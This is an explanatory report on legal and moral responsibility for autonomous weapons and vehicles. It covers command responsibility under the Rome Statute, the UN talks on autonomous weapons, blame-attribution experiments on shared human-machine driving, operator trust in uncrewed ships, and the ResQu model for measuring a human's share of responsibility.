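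State responsibility is the simpler of the two. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the rule. A machine is not a person, but the conduct of the people who launched it counts as the state's. In Robert Sparrow's example of an uncrewed aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, the state could owe reparation even if no court convicted anybody. It could not avoid this liability by blaming the manufacturer, because its own forces chose to use the weapon.

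A state must still have breached the law to be responsible. Some of the rules on attacks require feasible precautions rather than perfect results, so a state might argue that a rare malfunction after careful testing broke no rule. Even when a state is responsible, victims such as the dead soldiers' families may struggle to get a hearing, since international courts can usually judge a state only if it has accepted their jurisdiction.

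### When the commander answers

A commander can be guilty of a war crime that she neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the conditions. They work well for human troops and badly for machines:

| What a prosecutor has to show | Human troops who kill prisoners | An autonomous aircraft that bombs them |
|---|---|---|
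| The commander had effective control over the forces | They obeyed her orders | She could launch it but perhaps not recall it |
| Those forces committed a crime | Murder | The machine has no intent, so it cannot commit a crime |
| The crime resulted from her failure to control them properly | She tolerated earlier abuses | She launched it without proper tests |
| She knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to | Reports from the field | Test results and records of earlier flights |
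| She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power | She could have arrested the killers | She could have grounded the aircraft |

Most of these conditions resemble the four-part test. A commander needs authority and means to have control, information to have knowledge, and time to take measures. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not allowed enough for the limits on what he could do from another country. A commander whose aircraft is out of contact could make a similar argument.

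The second condition is the obstacle, because Article 28 concerns crimes by subordinates and a machine is not legally a subordinate. If a human operator deliberately sent the aircraft to kill prisoners, the operator committed the crime and the commander may answer for failing to prevent it. But there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented if the aircraft chose the target by itself.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with killing the soldiers herself, using the aircraft as her weapon. The difficulty then is intent. Under Article 30 she must normally have meant to cause the deaths or known that they would follow in the ordinary course of events, which the court's appeal judges interpret as virtual certainty. Suppose that tests show the aircraft attacking surrendering troops in one encounter out of 50. An officer who launches it once accepts a 2 per cent chance if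 it meets such troops, which is reckless but far from certain. A general who approves it for a whole war, expecting 300 such encounters, is in a different position:

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

A person who sees a weapon's test results and approves it for repeated use can be almost sure that it will unlawfully kill somebody, though she cannot know when or whom. It is unclear whether a court would treat this as knowledge. If it did, it would also need a test of what is reasonable, because any weapon with a known failure rate will eventually fail if armies use it often enough. Still, the calculation is a reason to examine the decision of the person who approved the weapon, since she saw the results and could have rejected it.

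The ministry's training card *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* borrows the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison of an autonomous weapon to a military dog. If the dog attacks somebody it shouldn't, its handler is accountable, perhaps along with a trainer who concealed its temper. The analogy avoids the problem with subordinates, because a dog, like a weapon, isn't a subordinate, and we judge what its handler did. But a careless handler has usually been negligent, which is a lesser wrong than murder. Military law can punish a commander for neglecting her duty, and in many cases that would be the accurate charge, although it would not satisfy Sparrow.

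### Two more years of talks at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. They work by consensus, so a few opponents can block a text that most states support. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2022 the treaty's expert group added that a state is responsible for all its wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons.

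The group again agreed on responsibility in September 2026. In November, governments decided to spend two more years working on an instrument without settling its legal status, so the result could be a binding treaty or a set of recommendations.

Supporters of a treaty include Austria, many developing countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest by place, duration and type of target. Supporters argue that voluntary promises are weakest in war, when each side fears that the other will break them. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining. The vote showed wide concern, but states that support talks may not accept a ban.

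Russia and India have long resisted a new binding treaty, and the United States has preferred voluntary measures. Britain told the UN Secretary-General that there is "no gap" in how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons (see the card on accountability gaps). Britain is right that the law applies, and states already have to check whether new weapons are lawful. But even when the law applies, nobody may be guilty of a crime when a weapon kills somebody it shouldn't, as the difficulty with Article 28 shows. Opponents have a stronger practical argument that a treaty the main military powers refuse to join would not restrain the weapons most likely to be used, and that inspectors would struggle to verify what a weapon's software can do.

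Leaving the legal status open keeps both sides in the talks and lets them draft the rules before they argue about whether to make them legally binding. But it also takes time, and armed forces will keep buying these weapons while the talks continue.

The British rule on duty holders requires more than the principle that humans remain responsible. Governments could adopt the British rule in a treaty or in voluntary guidance, and could tell one another how often an officer had used it to reject a weapon.

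## Whom people blame, and whether clear responsibility raises trust

A navy can name a duty holder for every boat it launches, and a robotaxi company can name a responsible person for every shift. Both may hope this makes people trust the system more. Experiments have shown a good deal about whom people blame after a crash, but much less about whether naming someone beforehand changes how much people trust the system.

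### Acceptance, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose that a city opens a driverless ferry, which a woman in a control room supervises. "Trust" in the ferry could mean any of three things:

- **Acceptance:** whether residents are willing to board the ferry or share the river with it.
- **Reliance:** how far the supervisor lets the ferry steer itself without checking it or stepping in.
- **Trustworthiness:** whether the ferry is safe enough to deserve either.

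Residents might refuse to board a safe ferry. The supervisor might distrust the ferry's radar but rely on it because she has no alternative. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a study of automated cars, people who trusted the car more tended to choose more autonomy for it (a correlation of 0.58). But their trust stayed fairly stable across traffic scenarios, while the autonomy they chose depended heavily on the scenario.

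A clear chain of responsibility could help with all three, under certain conditions:

| | What the chain could provide | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Somebody to complain to and claim money from | That person or body replies and can put things right |
| Reliance | A supervisor who knows which decisions are hers and when to step in | She has the information and time to do it |
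| Trustworthiness | A reason to take care beforehand, and evidence after a failure | Penalties reach the people who can make the ferry safer, and the records are honest |

More trust is not always better. If a company answered every complaint within a day but ran a dangerous ferry, its passengers would be better off trusting it less.

### Blame when a human and a machine share the driving

Awad and Levine (2020) and their colleagues ran five studies in which people read about an imaginary crash that killed a pedestrian. The cars of most interest had two drivers. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver had to watch and correct any mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. The crash happened in one of two ways:

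- **Missed intervention:** the primary driver stays on a course that will kill the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve. Both have made a mistake.
- **Bad intervention:** the primary driver is on a safe course, and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver has made a mistake.

The first study used 786 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each of them at random to one of four kinds of car. They rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The table gives the average of both ratings, from an earlier version of the paper by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*:

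| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Missed intervention: primary, secondary | Bad intervention: primary, secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74, 74 | 21, 84 |
| Human | Machine | 78, 53 | 19, 84 |
| Machine | Human | 57, 73 | 16, 87 |
| Machine | Machine | 68, 69 | 22, 81 |

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whoever had swerved, with little difference between humans and machines. After a missed intervention, they blamed the machine less than the human, but only because it was sharing the car with a human. When two machines shared a car and made the same mistakes, their blame ratings were 68 and 69.

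The human supervisor's score was almost the same whether they supervised a machine (73) or another human (74). The machine received somewhat less blame than a human in its place. Most of that difference was a drop in total blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone it would have shifted to the human supervisor.

The second study added cars with a single driver. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, its average score was about 76, but the machine's score fell to about 60 when a human supervisor had also failed to swerve. A company could therefore reduce the blame it attracts by adding a supervisor, even one who has no real chance of preventing a crash. Participants also gave about 33 points to the person sitting in the fully automated car, who was not driving.

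These differences were much smaller in some of the later studies:

| Study | People | What they read | Extra points for the human after a missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

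The figures for the second and third studies include only people who read about shared cars. The earlier version of the paper reported no reliable difference in the third study, while the published version reported a small one.

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion because its sample was representative of the US population. The human got more blame in 82 per cent of the demographic groups, but the average difference was only 2.6 points out of 100 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 4.3). Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence about juries, though there are good reasons for such rules. The study also left out fully automated cars, so it cannot show whether adding a human supervisor would reduce the general public's blame of a company.

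Nobody knows why people blame the machine less. Participants in the first two studies rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's driving does not explain the difference. Because the studies varied who was driving but not how much time the supervisor had to react, they don't show whether people would excuse a supervisor who had only two seconds.

### Ambulance crews who hold themselves responsible

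People sometimes accept responsibility for a machine that they would not be controlling. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked them to imagine an ambulance that drives itself, so that the crew need not touch the wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible for a crash:

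| | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

Thirty of the 34 gave the same answer for both kinds of driving. Those who chose the crew both times assigned the crew about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average. But the staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, were less willing to ride in it and felt more anxious.

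So trust fell while views on responsibility hardly changed. Trust evidently depends on other things too, such as how difficult the driving is. The survey can't show how trust would change if somebody else became responsible, because it included no such case. It was also small, and everybody answered each question about ordinary driving first, which may have encouraged them to repeat their answer about responsibility.

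One participant would not use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving. A rule that makes the crew responsible for the ambulance might therefore reassure patients but discourage the crew. Making the manufacturer responsible might be more acceptable to the crew, provided they still knew when they had to step in.

### What ship operators need before they rely on a ship

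For her doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed 11 operators of uncrewed ships and other experts, five of whom had never operated one. She asked what would make them trust or distrust a ship, and sorted their remarks into 28 categories. The two largest concerned what the displays show and how operators monitor the ship's systems.

Unexplained faults were particularly damaging to trust. One operator lost confidence in a ship whose thrusters and communications failed at random intervals, and nobody could find out why. Another said that satellite positions in parts of the eastern Mediterranean could be off by up to a mile. A third stopped trusting the other instruments after the system that identifies nearby ships failed.

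The operators wanted several sources of information they could check against one another, and they wanted to know how old each reading was. They also wanted to see the ship work in different conditions. Lynch recommends explaining what went wrong after a fault and giving operators time to rebuild their trust, for instance through short trials before the ship returns to full service.

None of the 28 categories covers who answers for the ship. This is only weak evidence that operators do not care, because Lynch used an existing set of categories that deals with information, actions and experience. One operator's remark suggests how a clear chain of responsibility could help. The operator told Lynch that officers on a conventional ship call the captain straight away when they are unsure what another vessel is doing. A remote operator who knew whom to call and could expect an answer would also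 step in sooner.

Distrust does not guarantee that an operator will notice a fault. Lynch cites a study by Palbar Misas and colleagues in which most of the navigation students trusted their systems only slightly, yet took eight minutes on average to stop trusting a faulty one. In that time a ship travelling at 12 knots covers:

12 × 8/60 = 1.6 nautical miles

In another study she cites, 70 per cent of navigation officers failed to notice that a gyrocompass was drifting while they monitored radar displays. Training may not solve the problem either. When researchers taught operators of remotely piloted aircraft to match their trust to the system's abilities, failures damaged their trust less, but the operators did not get better at detecting failures. Telling these people they were responsible would not have given them a clearer sign of the fault.

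### Few experiments change who is responsible

Few recent experiments appear to test directly whether clear responsibility raises trust. To do so, researchers would have to tell different groups that different people are liable for the same vehicle, then measure how much each group trusts it. In most studies, researchers instead describe a crash and ask who should be responsible.

Cho (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered a randomised experiment with 4,200 people in the part on law. Before judging a case, some receive general information about civil lawsuits, while others learn how liability encourages companies to invest in safety. The results should show whether explaining the purpose of liability changes people's verdicts, but not whether liability changes their trust.

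*Not in Control, but Liable?*, an article on accidents involving fully automated vehicles, cites a 2021 paper by Liu, Du and Li on the psychological consequences of assigning legal responsibility to the wrong party.

A good experiment would also separate the effect of naming a responsible person from the effect of saying that this person can intervene. Researchers could tell everybody that a named supervisor is responsible for the ferry, but tell only half of them that she can stop it. If both halves trusted the ferry equally, the name alone would be reassuring them. The researchers could also show some people a good safety record and others a bad one. Clear responsibility would do harm if it made people ignore the bad record.

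### How much difference does the human make?

An organisation can check whether the operator it names has any influence on what the system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share in an outcome by how much uncertainty about it remains once we know what the automation did. When software makes a recommendation and a person decides, the formula is:

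Responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Y is the software's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If something has two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An even chance gives 1 bit of uncertainty and a certainty gives 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before we know the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A result of 0 means the recommendation completely determines the action. A result of 1 means the recommendation gives no information about the action, so the human's share is total.

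Suppose, as an invented example, that a remote worker advises robotaxis at dark junctions. The software recommends "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and she rejects one in ten recommendations of each kind. The cars still go half the time overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the only uncertainty is whether she will reject it:

H(Z|Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

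Responsibility ≈ 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47

Her score would change as follows if she rejected more or fewer of them:

| Recommendations she rejects | Her share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 |
| Half, at random | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The worker has the final say in every row, so that alone does not guarantee a large share. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon whose operator can always overrule the software, and conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions. If the software identifies targets more accurately than the operator, a sensible operator will usually follow it. They therefore think a general policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading.

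The measure can give odd results, as the last two rows of the table show. A worker who tosses a coin gets the maximum score, while one who always does the opposite of what the software recommends gets zero because we can predict what she will do, even though she changes every outcome. The model assumes that operators are rational, which should rule out both cases, but real operators are not always rational.

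The score also reflects what people do rather than what they could have done. An operator who watches television and never intervenes scores zero, yet Rafaela Vasquez was rightly blamed for something close to that. The model ignores time, so it would not show that a warning came too late. It assumes stable conditions and an operator who knows how good the software is. It averages over many decisions, so it cannot divide the blame for a single crash. It also leaves out the executives who chose the software and the staffing.

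The measure is still useful as a warning. If an operator's share is close to zero, the company should find out whether the software is excellent or she is approving everything without looking. Checking a sample of her approvals against what happened would help.

### When naming somebody makes things worse

Naming a responsible person can reassure people without making them safer. If the ferry company puts the supervisor's photograph on its posters, residents may assume she can prevent a collision and no longer ask how she would do it. To avoid misleading them, the company could publish how quickly she can stop the ferry, how many ferries she watches, and how often she has overruled the software. Its performance would then have to match those figures, because a company can lose its permits, as Cruise did, when regulators cannot rely on its account.

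Fear of blame can also make an operator intervene too often. If the supervisor expects punishment for a collision but not for a delay, she has good reason to stop the ferry whenever she is unsure. Needless stops can strand passengers and put the ferry in the way of other boats.

But fear of blame can also discourage intervention. In the first study by Awad and Levine, a human supervisor got 87 points for swerving wrongly and 73 for failing to swerve. Suppose that a supervisor cares only about avoiding blame, and that swerving will kill somebody if the car was on a safe course. If p is the probability that the car is about to hit a pedestrian, she will swerve only when:

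p × 73 > (1 − p) × 87, or p > 0.54

Someone who cared only about saving lives would swerve whenever p was above 0.5, so the distortion is small. It is larger for a company designing an automatic override, which received 84 points for a wrong swerve and 53 for a missed one. By the same calculation, the company would want the override to act only when p was above about 0.61.

These figures come from online volunteers who judged imaginary crashes, so they show what operators might fear rather than what they do. Awad and Levine suggest that some drivers may learn to leave a machine's mistake uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame. Braking, unlike swerving, seldom kills anybody, so a nervous operator may well brake too often. An organisation can reduce both problems by judging an intervention by what the operator knew at the time rather than by the outcome.

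Fear of blame may also lead people to hide mistakes. If the ferry has 40 near misses in a year and frightened supervisors report only ten, it will look four times safer than it is. Managers will see less reason to repair it, and residents will accept it because of an incomplete safety record. The company should therefore record near misses automatically rather than rely only on staff to report them. It should also promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, but still punish recklessness and attempts to hide what happened.
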